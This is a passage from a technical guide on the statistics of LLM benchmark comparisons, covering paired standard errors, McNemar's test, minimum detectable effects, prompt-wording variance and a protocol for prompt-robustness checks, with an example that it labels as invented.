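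Instructions can also conflict over whether the reasoning or the answer comes first. Jo (2026), in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. When a ten-line prompt told the model to work through the situation, task, action and result, it correctly chose driving in all 20 runs. When the same method was part of a prompt of more than 60 lines from an interview-coaching product, the model answered correctly in 0 of 20 runs with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

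Jo tested only one question and didn't run the long prompt without the reasoning method, so the interaction can't be calculated. The responses suggest a cause. The long prompt included the instruction "Lead with specifics", which encourages the model to answer before it reasons. One response began "Short answer: Walk." and then correctly explained that the car has to be at the car wash.

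## How small an effect a benchmark comparison can detect

In Fan's test of output formats, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 4 points lower on GPQA Diamond with a JSON prompt than with a free-form one. The gap is eight questions out of 198, which chance could easily produce. To judge it, an evaluator needs to know how large a difference chance tends to cause, because that limits how small a real effect the benchmark can detect.

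*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) treats the questions in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger, imaginary pool of similar questions, an approach that later work has extended and disputed. The evaluator wants to know the score on the whole pool, which the benchmark only estimates. The benchmark score is uncertain even if the model gives the same answers every time, because another draw might have contained easier questions. This assumption doesn't suit every purpose. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the example of someone preparing for a driving test with published questions, who cares about exactly those questions. But a claim that JSON harms scientific reasoning needs the assumption, because the claim covers more than 198 particular questions.

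### The standard error of a paired difference

Give each question a change score $X_i$. It is +1 if the model was right only with the free-form prompt, −1 if it was right only with JSON, and 0 if the result was the same under both. The average of these scores is the difference in accuracy, $D$. Squaring turns every +1 and −1 into 1, so the average of the squares is $d$, the share of discordant questions. The variance of the change scores is the average of the squares minus the square of the average, or $d - D^2$. Averaging over $n$ independent questions divides the variance by $n$, so the standard error of the difference is

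$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{d-D^2}{n}}.$$

In Fan's test, 17 questions were right only in free form and 9 only in JSON:

$$d=\frac{17+9}{198}=0.131,\qquad D=\frac{17-9}{198}=0.040,\qquad \mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{0.131-0.0016}{198}}=0.026.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, which here gives a range of −1.0 to +9.1 points. The JSON prompt might therefore have lowered Opus's score by about nine points or had no effect.

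An evaluator who has only the two accuracies, $p_A$ and $p_B$, must treat them as if they came from separate sets of questions:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{unpaired}}=\sqrt{\frac{p_A(1-p_A)+p_B(1-p_B)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of the difference in accuracy between two prompts is usually much larger if the analysis doesn't pair the answers by question. When Kassis compared a baseline prompt with a profession profile on SuperGPQA, 77 of the 1,193 questions were discordant, meaning that the answer was correct under only one of the two prompts. The standard error is 1.8 points unpaired and 0.7 points paired, so an unpaired analysis would need more than six times as many questions to be equally precise.

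Pairing helps because a hard question tends to be hard under both prompts, so its difficulty cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The more the two sets of results agree, the larger the benefit. Wang compared many pairs of different models and found that pairing typically cuts the variance by about half. Kassis compared two prompts on one model, and pairing cut the variance by 84%. Prompt experiments therefore gain more from pairing than comparisons between models do.

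### McNemar's exact test

McNemar's test uses only the discordant questions. Its exact version treats each one as a coin toss between the two prompts and calculates the chance of a split at least as uneven as the observed one. For 17 against 9, it is

$$p = 2\sum_{k=17}^{26}\binom{26}{k}\left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^{26} = 0.169.$$

With 26 discordant questions, a split of 18 to 8 would not be significant (p = 0.076), but 19 to 7 would be (p = 0.029). Opus would therefore have had to score about 6 points lower with JSON for the difference to be significant. With five or fewer discordant questions, even a one-sided split isn't significant.

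Other versions of the test give somewhat different values. The ordinary version uses a normal approximation, and the "mid-p" version counts only half the probability of the observed split. Both give about 0.12 for Fan's counts. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) compared five methods on simulated data with 500 questions. All of them produced false positives at close to the intended rate of 5%, but the exact test was slightly too cautious. When the true effect was large enough for an 80% chance of detection, the exact test typically found it 76% of the time, compared with 79% for the ordinary and mid-p versions.

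The choice of significance test changes the conclusion only in borderline cases. Kotawala found such a case on HellaSwag, a benchmark of everyday reasoning, where Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B differed by 0.46 points over 10,042 questions. The ordinary test gave p = 0.049 and the exact test gave p = 0.054. A conclusion that depends on the choice of test is too weak to rely on.

### The minimum detectable effect

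Suppose the true difference is $\delta$. Estimates from repeated experiments would scatter around $\delta$, and one of them is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% of the estimates to pass that threshold, $\delta$ must lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable effect is therefore

$$\delta_{\min} = (1.96+0.84)\times\mathrm{SE} \approx 2.8\times\mathrm{SE}.$$

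The smallest effect that Fan's GPQA test could reliably detect is about 7 points, or 14 questions. If JSON really lowered Opus's accuracy by 4 points, a test of this size would show a significant loss only about a third of the time.

Turning the formula round gives the number of questions needed for a chosen effect:

$$n \approx \frac{7.85\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}.$$

When 13.1% of questions are discordant, detecting a 2-point difference takes about 2,600 questions, or 13 times the size of GPQA Diamond. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of questions needed. The table gives minimum detectable effects for four benchmarks, with one answer per question under each prompt.

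| Benchmark | Questions | 5% discordant | 13% discordant |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 4.5 points | 7.2 points |
| MATH-500 | 500 | 2.8 points | 4.5 points |
| GSM8K | 1,319 | 1.7 points | 2.8 points |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |

The table excludes the 30 problems of one year's AIME because the approximation is inaccurate for so few problems. With 13% discordance, only about four problems would be discordant, so McNemar's exact test could not reach significance even if they all went the same way.

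To use the formula, the evaluator has to estimate $d$ before the experiment, from earlier data or a small trial run. Two prompts with nearly the same wording may give different results on 5% of questions, while a long schema may change far more answers. If the estimate is too low, the planned test will be too small.

### Disputes over power calculations

Power is the chance that a test detects an effect of a given size. Kotawala finds that a paired test typically needs less than half as many questions as an unpaired one, but wrongly describes Miller's sample-size formula as unpaired. Miller states that the formula assumes a paired analysis, and it subtracts the covariance between the two sets of scores. Kotawala's figure therefore shows a real benefit of pairing but doesn't correct Miller's formula.

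Kotawala also warns that a common shortcut gives half the number of questions required. The shortcut multiplies the number of questions from an unpaired calculator by $1-\rho$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two sets of results. In his example, the accuracies are 65% and 60% and $\rho$ is 0.3, so the shortcut reduces the calculator's 736 questions to 515, although the correct number is 1,028. He attributes the 736 to a standard textbook and two widely used programs, G\*Power and R's pwr package.

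But the ordinary unpaired formula gives about 1,470 questions per prompt for these accuracies, and multiplying that by 0.7 gives roughly the correct answer. The starting figure of 736 is the number of questions needed to compare a single accuracy with a fixed value, so the error seems to lie there rather than in the adjustment for pairing. Working from the share of discordant questions avoids the problem because it doesn't require a correlation or an adjustment.

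Calculating power after the experiment from the observed difference is disputed, because the calculation only restates the p-value. Any result with p = 0.05 has an observed power of about 50%, whatever the true effect is. Fan's result has an observed power of about 35%, but this doesn't show that JSON harms Opus and that the test was too small to detect it.

Kotawala accepts this objection but recommends a related number, the benchmark's size divided by the size needed to detect the observed gap. For Fan's test, this ratio is 198 divided by about 620, or 0.32. Kotawala says the ratio adds no information to the p-value for a single comparison, and presents it as a guide to benchmark design. Applied to the ten best models on an MMLU-Pro leaderboard, it shows that four of the nine gaps between adjacent models were too small to detect reliably, even with 12,032 questions. For prompt experiments,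 the minimum detectable effect seems more useful, because an evaluator can calculate it before seeing any difference.

### Repeated answers to the same question

The variance of the change scores has two sources. The prompt may truly help on some questions and hurt on others, and the model may also give different answers when it runs the same prompt again. Let $\omega^2$ be the variance, across questions, of the true change in the probability of a correct answer. Let $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ be the average variances of single answers around those probabilities. If the model answers each question $K$ times under each prompt and the evaluator averages the scores, Miller's formula becomes

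$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\omega^2+(\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/K}{n}}.$$

Adding questions shrinks every term, but sampling more answers per question shrinks only the $\sigma^2$ terms. When $K=1$, the numerator equals $d-D^2$, so the single-run formula already includes both sources of variance.

An evaluator can check how much repeats would help by running one prompt twice. If the model answers a question correctly with probability $p$, two answers to it get different scores with probability $2p(1-p)$, so the share of questions whose scores change between runs is an estimate of $2\sigma^2$. In Kassis's repeated SuperGPQA runs, this share was 7.4% for the baseline and 7.1% for the profile, so $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$ is about 0.07. That is as large as the total variance between the two prompts in the main test, which seems to leave almost nothing for $\omega^2$.

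Repeating runs should therefore narrow the interval substantially, and it did. A single run on the 280 repeated questions would give a 95% interval of about ±3.0 points. Kassis averaged three runs and got an interval of ±2.1 points, from −1.4 to +2.8.

Fan's counts don't show how much of the 13% discordance on GPQA Diamond would have arisen from rerunning one prompt. If reruns of either prompt changed 8% of the results, then $\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2$ would be 0.08 and $\omega^2$ about 0.05. Repeats would have these effects:

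| Answers per question and prompt | Standard error | Minimum detectable effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.6 points | 7.2 points |
| 4 | 1.9 points | 5.3 points |
| 8 | 1.7 points | 4.9 points |
| Unlimited | 1.6 points | 4.5 points |

Most of the benefit comes from the first few repeats. In this example, detecting a 2-point effect would take nearly 1,000 questions even with unlimited answers to each, so 198 questions are too few.

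Researchers disagree on whether to add repeated answers or more questions. Wang found that in paired comparisons, a model's answers to the same question usually vary more than results vary between questions, so averaging repeated answers greatly increases power. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, pairing lowered the difference needed for significance from 11 to 8 points, and adding repeats lowered it to between 2 and 4. Yang (2026) concluded in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why* that adding questions raises power far more effectively than adding answers to each question.

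The formula reconciles them because Yang's tests mostly used between 64 and 256 answers per question, by which point the $\sigma^2$ terms had nearly vanished. If the total number of answers per prompt is fixed at $M$, then $n = M/K$ and the variance is $(K\omega^2+\sigma_A^2+\sigma_B^2)/M$, which is smallest at $K=1$. New questions are therefore always better than repeats when they are available at no extra cost. Repeats are useful because most benchmarks have a fixed number of questions.

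Two shortcuts lead to wrong error bars. An evaluator who runs 198 questions ten times doesn't have 1,980 independent results, so the error bars must be calculated from the average score for each question. Lowering the temperature to 0 removes most of the variation between runs, but it can increase the variation between questions. Miller gives the example of true-or-false questions on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly from 0 to 100%. At temperature 0, the model always gives its more likely answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4, and repeating the questions can't reduce it.

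### More questions cannot average out one wording

All of these standard errors apply to a comparison between two exact prompts. They are enough to assess a claim that "You are a physics expert." has no effect. A claim about expert personas in general also depends on the evaluator's choice of wording, since another wording might have scored a point higher or lower.

Suppose the evaluator samples $W$ wordings of each condition and asks every question with each of them. If the true accuracies of different wordings have variances $\tau_A^2$ and $\tau_B^2$, and $V/n$ is the remaining variance from questions and answers, then

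$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{\tau_A^2+\tau_B^2}{W}+\frac{V}{n}}.$$

The number of questions appears only in the last term. Hua and colleagues found that accuracy on ARC-Challenge varied between templates with a standard deviation of about 1 point for most models. Part of that spread comes from the limited number of questions, so 1 point is a high estimate of $\tau$. With $\tau$ at 1 point and a single wording of each condition, the wordings alone contribute a standard error of 1.4 points. The minimum detectable effect then can't fall below about 4 points, however many questions the benchmark has. Ten wordings per condition would lower this limit to about 1.3 points.

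Adding questions reduces the variation due to prompt wording if the evaluator draws a new wording for each question, but not in the usual design, which uses one wording for the whole benchmark. Wang groups prompt formatting with the random variation between answers, which obscures this difference. Drawing from a list of five wordings only partly removes the dependence on wording, because the result still depends on which five are on the list.

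With so few wordings, the estimate of $\tau$ is poor, so the interval should use a larger multiplier. For example, if the evaluator calculates the interval from the differences for five wordings, the multiplier should be 2.78 instead of 1.96.

### Intervals from few questions

The 1.96 in these intervals relies on the central limit theorem, according to which the average of many independent values is approximately normally distributed. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, argue that a few hundred questions may be too few for this approximation. In their simulations of benchmarks with known true accuracies, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer questions.

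To bootstrap an interval for a paired comparison, a program draws $n$ questions at random from the benchmark, with repeats allowed, and keeps both prompts' results for each one. It calculates the difference, repeats the process perhaps 10,000 times, and takes the middle 95% of the differences as the interval. Miller considers this unnecessary for simple averages because the formula gives nearly the same answer. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are also too narrow when the sample is small, since the method can only reuse the questions already in the benchmark.

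They recommend the Wilson interval or a Bayesian one for a single accuracy. The Bayesian version first treats every accuracy from 0 to 100% as equally plausible, then updates on the results. If a model gets all 20 questions right, the normal approximation gives an interval from 100% to 100%, while the Bayesian one runs from 84% to 99.9%. For paired differences, they recommend a Bayesian model that allows for the correlation between the two sets of results. This model takes more work to set up, and with little data its result depends somewhat on the starting assumption.

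Kotawala's simulations don't contradict this. The standard paired methods worked well in them, but they used 500 questions. In paired comparisons, the number of discordant questions matters as well as the total. Fan's AIME result has only 13 discordant questions. The normal formula gives an interval from just above 0 to 10.5 points, which would make the loss significant, but McNemar's exact test gives p = 0.092, which is not significant. The exact test is safer when so few questions are discordant.

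In Kassis's data, the baseline and the profile had no discordant questions among 87 numerical chemistry questions with the model at its minimal reasoning setting. Both the formula and the bootstrap then give an interval from 0 to 0. But if the true discordance were 3%, there would be a 7% chance of seeing none in 87 questions, so a difference of a few points remains possible.

### Questions that come in groups

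The formulas also assume that questions are independent. Reading tests often ask several questions about one passage, and a prompt that leads the model to misread the passage may change all of those answers together. Miller's remedy is to add up the deviations within each group before squaring them:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}\Big(\sum_{i\in c}(X_i-D)\Big)^2}.$$

If every question is its own group, this is the ordinary paired formula. If 200 questions come from 40 passages and the five changes in each passage are always identical, the test contains only 40 independent results and the standard error is 2.2 times as large. In Miller's data for single models on two reading benchmarks, grouping tripled the standard error on DROP but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H.

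It is less clear whether the subjects of a broad benchmark count as groups. Kotawala treated MMLU-Pro's 14 subjects this way, which raised the number of unresolved gaps between neighbouring models from four to six out of nine. Resolving the gap between one pair of models required 432 questions under the assumption of independence but 13,621 after the correction, because the gap came mostly from a few subjects. Other ways of grouping the questions left between five and nine gaps unresolved. The correction makes sense for a claim that should hold in subjects outside the benchmark, but it is too strict for a claim about the average over these 14 subjects.

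Grouping can also make an interval narrower, as it did for Kassis's result on MedXpertQA, a medical benchmark. Resampling whole body systems gave an interval from a loss of 4.5 points to a loss of 0.3 with the profile, while resampling questions within body systems gave one from a loss of 5.0 to a gain of 0.5. Twelve body systems are too few to estimate the variation between them well, so the apparent significance of this loss is doubtful even before any correction for the number of comparisons.

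### Correcting for many comparisons

At the 5% level, 20 independent tests of prompts that have no effect have a 64% chance of producing at least one significant result. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 20 would need p < 0.0025 to count as significant. Holm's method is less strict and gives the same protection. It compares the smallest of $m$ p-values with $0.05/m$, the next smallest with $0.05/(m-1)$ and so on, and stops at the first p-value that exceeds its threshold.

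Kassis compared the matched profile with four other prompts on each of nine benchmarks. Four of these 36 comparisons had a 95% interval that excluded zero, and chance would produce about two. On MedXpertQA, for example, the model answered 6 questions correctly only with the profile and 18 only with the general guide to scientific rigour, which gives p = 0.023. With four comparisons per benchmark, Holm's correction sets a threshold of 0.0125 for the smallest p-value, so neither this difference nor any other was significant after correction.

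A Bonferroni correction for 40 comparisons sets a stricter threshold, which by Kotawala's calculation multiplies the required number of questions by 2.1. The correction is stricter than necessary when the tests are closely related, as they are when every new prompt is compared with the same baseline on the same questions. In a study that compared models at many numbers of attempts per question, Yang instead resampled whole questions, kept all the results for each one together and recorded the largest deviation among all the comparisons. The intervals then widen only as much as the correlations require. Of nine published models that Yang tested at their usual token limits, only one reliably led with few attempts and fell behind with many, and that result was no longer reliable after a correction for the number of models.

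A correction for multiple comparisons must count the comparisons the evaluator abandoned. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) used McNemar's test to search for details that change a model's decisions, such as a sentence about religion in a loan application. Its Bonferroni correction counted every detail that entered testing, including those dropped early. With 2,500 applications, the test could still detect a 3.7-point difference in approval rates after this correction.

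Arcuschin and colleagues also checked the results several times as the data came in. With an ordinary threshold, this would produce more false positives, because each check is another chance to cross it, so they used a threshold that starts very strict and relaxes later. For an overall false positive rate of 5%, a first check halfway through requires p < 0.006. Stopping early cut their costs by about a third.

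### Showing that a difference is small

Fan's result on HLE shows that a non-significant test does not rule out a meaningful effect. The split was 41 to 40, which gives a p-value of 1.0, but the 95% interval for the loss due to the format runs from −3.3 to +3.7 points. The result is therefore compatible with a loss of 3 points, which many developers would care about.

An equivalence test like Ku's assumes that two prompts differ by at least a chosen margin unless the data show otherwise. With a margin of 2 points, it tries to reject both the possibility that the true difference is at least 2 points in favour of one prompt and the possibility that it is at least 2 points in favour of the other. If it rejects both at the 5% level, the prompts count as equivalent. This is the same as checking whether the 90% interval for the difference lies entirely between −2 and +2. Using a 95% interval makes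 the test stricter because the interval is wider.

Kassis's 95% interval for the average effect of the matched profile runs from −1.5 to +0.2 points. It lies entirely within 2 points of zero, so the profile passes even the stricter version of the equivalence test. This rules out an average gain or loss of 2 points on these nine benchmarks, for one model at one setting. However, Kassis did not choose a margin in advance and does not claim equivalence. Choosing the margin after seeing the interval weakens the evidence, although Ku also used a 2-point margin for the law exam.

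Gains on some benchmarks could also offset losses on others in the average. None of the nine separate 95% intervals lies entirely within 2 points of zero. Those for SuperGPQA, ChemBench and SciKnowEval extend past that limit by 0.2 points or less, and some of the narrower 90% intervals might fit within it. The interval for finding errors in laboratory protocols extends to a loss of 4.8 points, so that test is too small to rule out a loss of more than 2 points.

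Proving equivalence takes slightly more data than detecting a difference of the same size. If the true difference is zero, an 80% chance of passing requires

$$n \approx \frac{8.6\,d}{m^2},$$

where $m$ is the margin. With the discordance from Fan's GPQA test and a margin of 2 points, that is about 2,800 questions. With only 198 questions, the smallest margin the test could reliably confirm is 7.5 points.

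Small effects are much easier to detect when fewer questions are discordant, meaning answered correctly under one prompt but not the other. On Ku's 1,037 law-exam questions, a 2-point margin is achievable if no more than about 5% of the questions are discordant. GPT-5 got fewer than 1.5% of the questions wrong under each prompt, so at most 3% could be discordant between any two prompts. The small distilled models, which failed the test, made far more errors, so many more of their questions could be discordant.

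## How to run a prompt-robustness check

In a prompt-robustness check, an evaluator gives a model the same questions under several prompt conditions and tests whether the differences in score are real and large enough to matter. Most of the effort goes into making sure that the prompt caused those differences. Several common faults lower the score more under one condition than under another, and the resulting gap can look like a change in reasoning.

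### Failed calls

When Kassis sent 1,200 SuperGPQA questions to Gemini 3.8 Flash, 27.9% of the baseline calls returned a provider error instead of an answer. The error rate was 14.3% with the one-sentence persona and 1.2% with the full profession profile. Calls with the general guide or the mismatched profile failed about as rarely as those with the matched one, so expertise did not explain the difference. Kassis doesn't know the cause but suggests that the provider's software may treat long prompts differently under heavy load.

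The effect of the prompt then depends on how the evaluator handles the failures. The middle row below is calculated from Kassis's counts.

| Treatment of failed calls | Baseline | One-sentence persona | Matched profile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count them as wrong | 54.0% | 63.7% | 71.6% |
| Leave them out | 74.9% | 74.3% | 72.4% |
| Retry them | 71.4% | 71.7% | 72.2% |

If failed calls count as wrong answers, the profile appears to add 17.6 points and a single sentence about an expert appears to add 9.7. Excluding failed calls puts the baseline 2.5 points ahead of the profile, probably because calls failed more often on hard questions. After retries, the gap between the baseline and the profile is less than a point.

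After retries, 42 baseline answers and no profile answers were still missing across all nine benchmarks. Kassis calculated the results twice, counting every missing answer as right and then as wrong. The average effect of the profile stayed between −1.1 and −0.1 points, so the missing answers could not have turned it into a gain.

### Changes at the provider

A provider can change the software behind a model without changing the model's name. In Fan's test of schema lengths, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 93% with the heavy JSON schema. Later reruns gave 60% and 63%, while Sonnet's scores under the other conditions stayed stable. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how the provider served the model and keeps the original 93% in the results.

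That explanation is possible, but it doesn't show that the original score is right. Perhaps the update made Sonnet write longer responses, in which case the longest schema would have hit the token limit first. It's impossible to tell without the length of the rerun responses. Fan's other batches drifted too, and GPT-4o-mini's score with the short prompt moved by up to about 6 points between batches.

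Evaluators who run open models on their own machines avoid unannounced updates, but they still have to keep the software fixed. Verma found that changing only the attention backend, one component of the program that runs the model, altered the generated text on 39% to 55% of prompts. He also cites a survey by Pape and colleagues in which one model's GSM8K accuracy varied by 16.6 points across five programs used to run it.

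### Answers that get cut off or misread

In Verma's first GSM8K run, Qwen3-8B got a misleading free-form score of 27.2% because its reasoning traces were truncated. Compared with that score, the 95.1% it later reached when the prompt requested JSON would have looked like a gain of 68 points.

Verma investigated because the model normally scores about 92%. A false score of 88% would have been easy to believe, so evaluators should count truncated responses under every condition, even when the score looks reasonable.

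A scorer can also miss correct answers more often in one format than in another. When Lee and colleagues compared their rule-based scorer for MATH-500 with a language model acting as judge, the rules missed correct answers in every format, but not equally often:

| Format | Marked wrong by the rules, right by the judge |
|---|---|
| Free-form | 3.3% |
| JSON | 4.4% |
| XML | 4.9% |
| LaTeX | 5.8% |
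| Markdown | 10.5% |

The opposite disagreement occurred in only about 0.1% of responses. The rules therefore added about 7 points to the apparent drop in score from Markdown. For example, they rejected "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when the key had "3,5,7". Lee and colleagues chose not to write a separate extractor for each format because some would have been more lenient than others.

The rule for extracting answers can matter even more. Verma saved one set of 1,319 GSM8K responses and scored it with three rules. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a fixed marker gave 87.9%. A looser rule, which looked for equals signs and phrases such as "final answer", gave 54.6% because it often picked up intermediate results.

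A prompt's instructions can make some questions impossible to answer correctly. Desai and colleagues found that 52 of 1,000 questions in bAbI, a set of simple reasoning tasks, needed a two-word route such as "west north", although the prompt allowed only one word. Of the 53 models they tested, 47 got all 52 questions wrong. Dropping the one-word rule could raise a model's score by up to 5 points without improving its reasoning.

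### The claim and the questions

The protocol below addresses these faults in the order an evaluator would meet them. A running example, with invented numbers, follows a hypothetical team that uses a language model to answer science questions and wants to know whether an expert persona or a JSON format would change the model's accuracy.

**The claim should include the smallest difference that matters.** A testable claim names the model, its settings, the pool of questions, the two conditions and this margin. "Personas don't help" is too vague to test. The margin should come from the decision that depends on the result. In Kassis's test, a SuperGPQA answer cost 0.54 cents with the baseline and 1.27 cents with the profile, so a buyer might want a gain of a few points for more than twice the price. The team decides it would change its prompt for a gain of 2 points but not for less.

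**The check is most informative on questions that the model sometimes gets wrong.** If the model answers nearly everything correctly, as GPT-5 did on Ku's law exam, the check can detect prompts that hurt its score but hardly any that help. Questions on which the model scores near the level of guessing are also a poor choice. SmolLM3-3B scored 22.9% on GPQA Diamond in free form, below the 25% expected from guessing, and enforced LaTeX raised its score by an average of 8.8 points. Lee and colleagues attribute the gain to the low starting point, because a format that forces a valid option helps even a model that is only guessing.

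Desai and colleagues screen out saturated benchmarks by dropping any where the gap between the best model and the median model is less than 5% of the possible range of scores. That suits a study that ranks models, but for a prompt check, the accuracy of the model being tested matters more. An accuracy between 40% and 80% leaves room for it to rise or fall.

Selecting questions by subject or difficulty is safer than selecting them by whether the model answered them correctly in a trial run. Suppose a model scores 75%, and 3.5% of all its answers change from right to wrong when the same prompt is run again. On the questions it first got right, it would score only about 95% in the rerun. An evaluator who used the first run as the baseline would see a drop of nearly 5 points even though the prompt had not changed.

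The team picks 5,000 questions from subjects in which its model scores about 75%, and sets aside another 200 for trial runs.

### Wordings and conditions

The team writes five sets of prompts, each with its own wording of every condition. It divides the questions at random into five groups of 1,000 and tests each group with a different set. This produces five separate estimates of every effect, and the spread among them reflects differences in wording as well as chance.

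When the team runs one prompt twice on the trial questions, 7% of the results change. If the true accuracy of different wordings of the same condition has a standard deviation of half a point, the formulas in the previous section give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of just under 2 points. Ten sets with 250 questions each would give about the same precision with half as many questions, but the team would have to write twice as many prompts.

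**Include controls for everything else that changes with the prompt.** The team uses eight conditions:

| Condition | Text around the question | Compare with | A difference would suggest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | System message left out | Empty | The default system prompt matters |
| Empty | System message with no text | A second run of itself | Nothing, since only chance separates them |
| Neutral text | As long as the persona, with no identity or advice | Empty | Any added text matters |
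| Expert | A persona from the question's field | Neutral text | The assigned identity matters |
| Mismatched expert | A persona from another field | Expert | The field of expertise matters |
| Prose | Reasoning and answer under plain headings | Empty | The required content matters |
| JSON | The same content in JSON fields | Prose | JSON syntax matters |
| Letter only | One letter and no working | Empty | The check can register a loss |

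The last three conditions use an empty system message so that only the answer instructions vary. If the model's chat template turns two conditions into the same string, one of them is redundant, so the team prints the final strings and checks for duplicates before it starts.

These controls take some care to write. Kassis's matched and mismatched profiles differed in length by a median of only 0.05%, but some of the mismatched profiles were still somewhat related to their questions. For example, questions on the lymphatic system were paired with the profile of a scientist in regenerative medicine. Fan's prose control didn't quite match the JSON schema in length, at 1,280 characters compared with 1,774.

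A team that only needs to choose a prompt can skip most of this and compare the candidate with the prompt it already uses. The extra conditions are for working out why a score changed.

A good robustness check includes a prompt change that is known to lower the score. Without one, finding no differences could mean either that the prompts don't matter or that the check is too insensitive to show that they do. For models that reason in their visible answers, forbidding any working usually lowers the score. For example, Fan's answer-only schema cut GPT-4o's accuracy to 17%.

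It works less well in reasoning mode, where Ku's letter-only prompt barely affected the frontier models. A lower reasoning setting may work instead, but the evaluator has to confirm that it took effect. Kassis requested minimal reasoning from Gemini 3.8 Flash, but the model still produced reasoning tokens in 536 of 586 SuperGPQA calls. Its accuracy hardly changed, but that is weak evidence of how it would perform without reasoning.

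Detecting a drop of 30 points also doesn't show that the check could detect a drop of 2. For a harder test, the team will run the empty condition twice and replace a random tenth of the second run's responses with letter-only ones. If letter-only answers lower the score by 30 points, this mixture should score about 3 points below the first run, and the analysis should detect that difference.

### Token limits and registration

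**Set one token limit for all conditions.** The trial questions show how long the responses get under the condition that produces the longest ones. Verma's results for Qwen3-8B on GSM8K, with reasoning mode off, show what to look for:

| Token limit | Responses cut off | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 99.1% | 4.9% |
| 256 | 59.2% | 51.6% |
| 512 | 3.0% | 92.0% |
| 1,024 | 0.2% | 93.2% |

In a separate run, raising the response limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens changed only 7 of 1,319 final answers. The average response grew only from 290 to 293 tokens, because most responses ended long before the limit. A high limit therefore adds few tokens, and it reduces truncation in conditions with long responses. At 2,048 tokens, 7% of the team's JSON responses are cut off, compared with 1% in the empty condition. At 8,192, fewer than 0.5% are cut off under any condition, so the team uses that limit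 throughout.

The team should register its analysis plan before the main run. The plan should fix the questions, prompts, margin, main comparisons, retry rule and grading rules. The three main comparisons are expert persona against neutral text, JSON output against prose, and expert persona against mismatched expert persona. All other comparisons are exploratory.

Kassis wrote such a plan, but the main evidence of when is a local file dated about 35 minutes before the first main run. A public registry would have been more convincing. Kassis did list every departure from the plan, including the longer series of retries, so readers can judge whether any change favoured one prompt.

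### Running and grading

**The team interleaves the conditions.** It sends all nine versions of each question (eight conditions and the repeat of the empty one) within a few minutes, in random order. If it finished one condition before starting the next, it couldn't tell whether scores differed because of the prompt or because of a change at the provider. With interleaving, a model update halfway through the run affects every condition about equally. The team also compares the early and late scores of the empty condition. A jump between them means the model changed during the run, and the results from before and after need separate analysis.

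Tests that use tools also need a fresh environment for every attempt. In Kassis's bioinformatics experiment, the cloud provider could reuse a machine with software from an earlier attempt still installed, which might have made later attempts faster. Kassis didn't record which attempts shared a machine, so can't rule this out.

For every call, the team saves the exact prompt, the time, the provider's reported model version, the token count, the reason the response ended and the retry count. It logs provider errors, refusals, truncated responses and unreadable answers in separate columns because each has a different remedy. The team retries failed calls but not wrong or unreadable answers, since repeated attempts would raise the score of whichever condition got more of them.

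**The team grades each answer without knowing which condition produced it.** A response in JSON reveals its format condition, so the team first uses a program to extract the final answer from each response. It then removes the condition labels, mixes the answers from all conditions and compares them with the key. Two people read 100 random responses per condition to check that the program extracted the answer the model gave.

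Testing a grader on made-up responses is an easy way to find faults before the main run. Kassis wrote 313 such responses for the bioinformatics problems and found two bugs. In another test, the normal grading rules accepted 16 of 32 answers that they should have rejected, including some that hedged between two options. Stricter rules would have rejected nearly all of these, but they changed none of the scores for the model's real responses.

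A fault distorts the comparison between conditions more when it affects them unequally. Some answer keys in Kassis's climate benchmark ended in a stray comma, so the grader rejected correct answers. Each of the five conditions lost six or seven answers this way, so fixing the fault changed the average effect of the profile by only about 0.1 points. The markup problem in MATH-500 distorted the results more because it mostly affected the structured formats.

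### Results of the invented check

The team makes 45,000 calls. At about a cent each, between Kassis's SuperGPQA costs for the short and long prompts, that comes to $450.

The logs are checked before the main comparisons. After retries, four responses are still missing from the empty condition and none from the others. Truncated or unreadable responses make up 0.7% of the JSON condition and 0.4% of the prose condition. Even if all the faulty JSON responses would have been right and all the faulty prose responses wrong, these faults could explain only 0.7 points of a gap between the two conditions.

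The empty condition scores 75.1% on the first run and 75.0% on the repeat, with 7% of individual results differing between the two. The letter-only prompt scores 44.6%. The mixture in which one-tenth of responses are letter-only scores 3.2 points below the first run (95% interval 2.0 to 4.4), so the check can detect a loss of about 3 points.

These are the main results, in percentage points:

| Set of prompts | Expert minus neutral text | JSON minus prose | Expert minus mismatched expert |
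|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.6 | −3.4 | +2.9 |
| 2 | −0.9 | −2.1 | −1.6 |
| 3 | +0.3 | −4.6 | +0.4 |
| 4 | +1.1 | −2.8 | +3.1 |
| 5 | −0.1 | −3.6 | −0.8 |
| Average | +0.2 | −3.3 | +0.8 |
| Standard error | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.95 |
| 90% interval | −0.5 to +0.9 | −4.2 to −2.4 | −1.2 to +2.8 |
| 95% interval | −0.7 to +1.1 | −4.5 to −2.1 | −1.8 to +3.4 |
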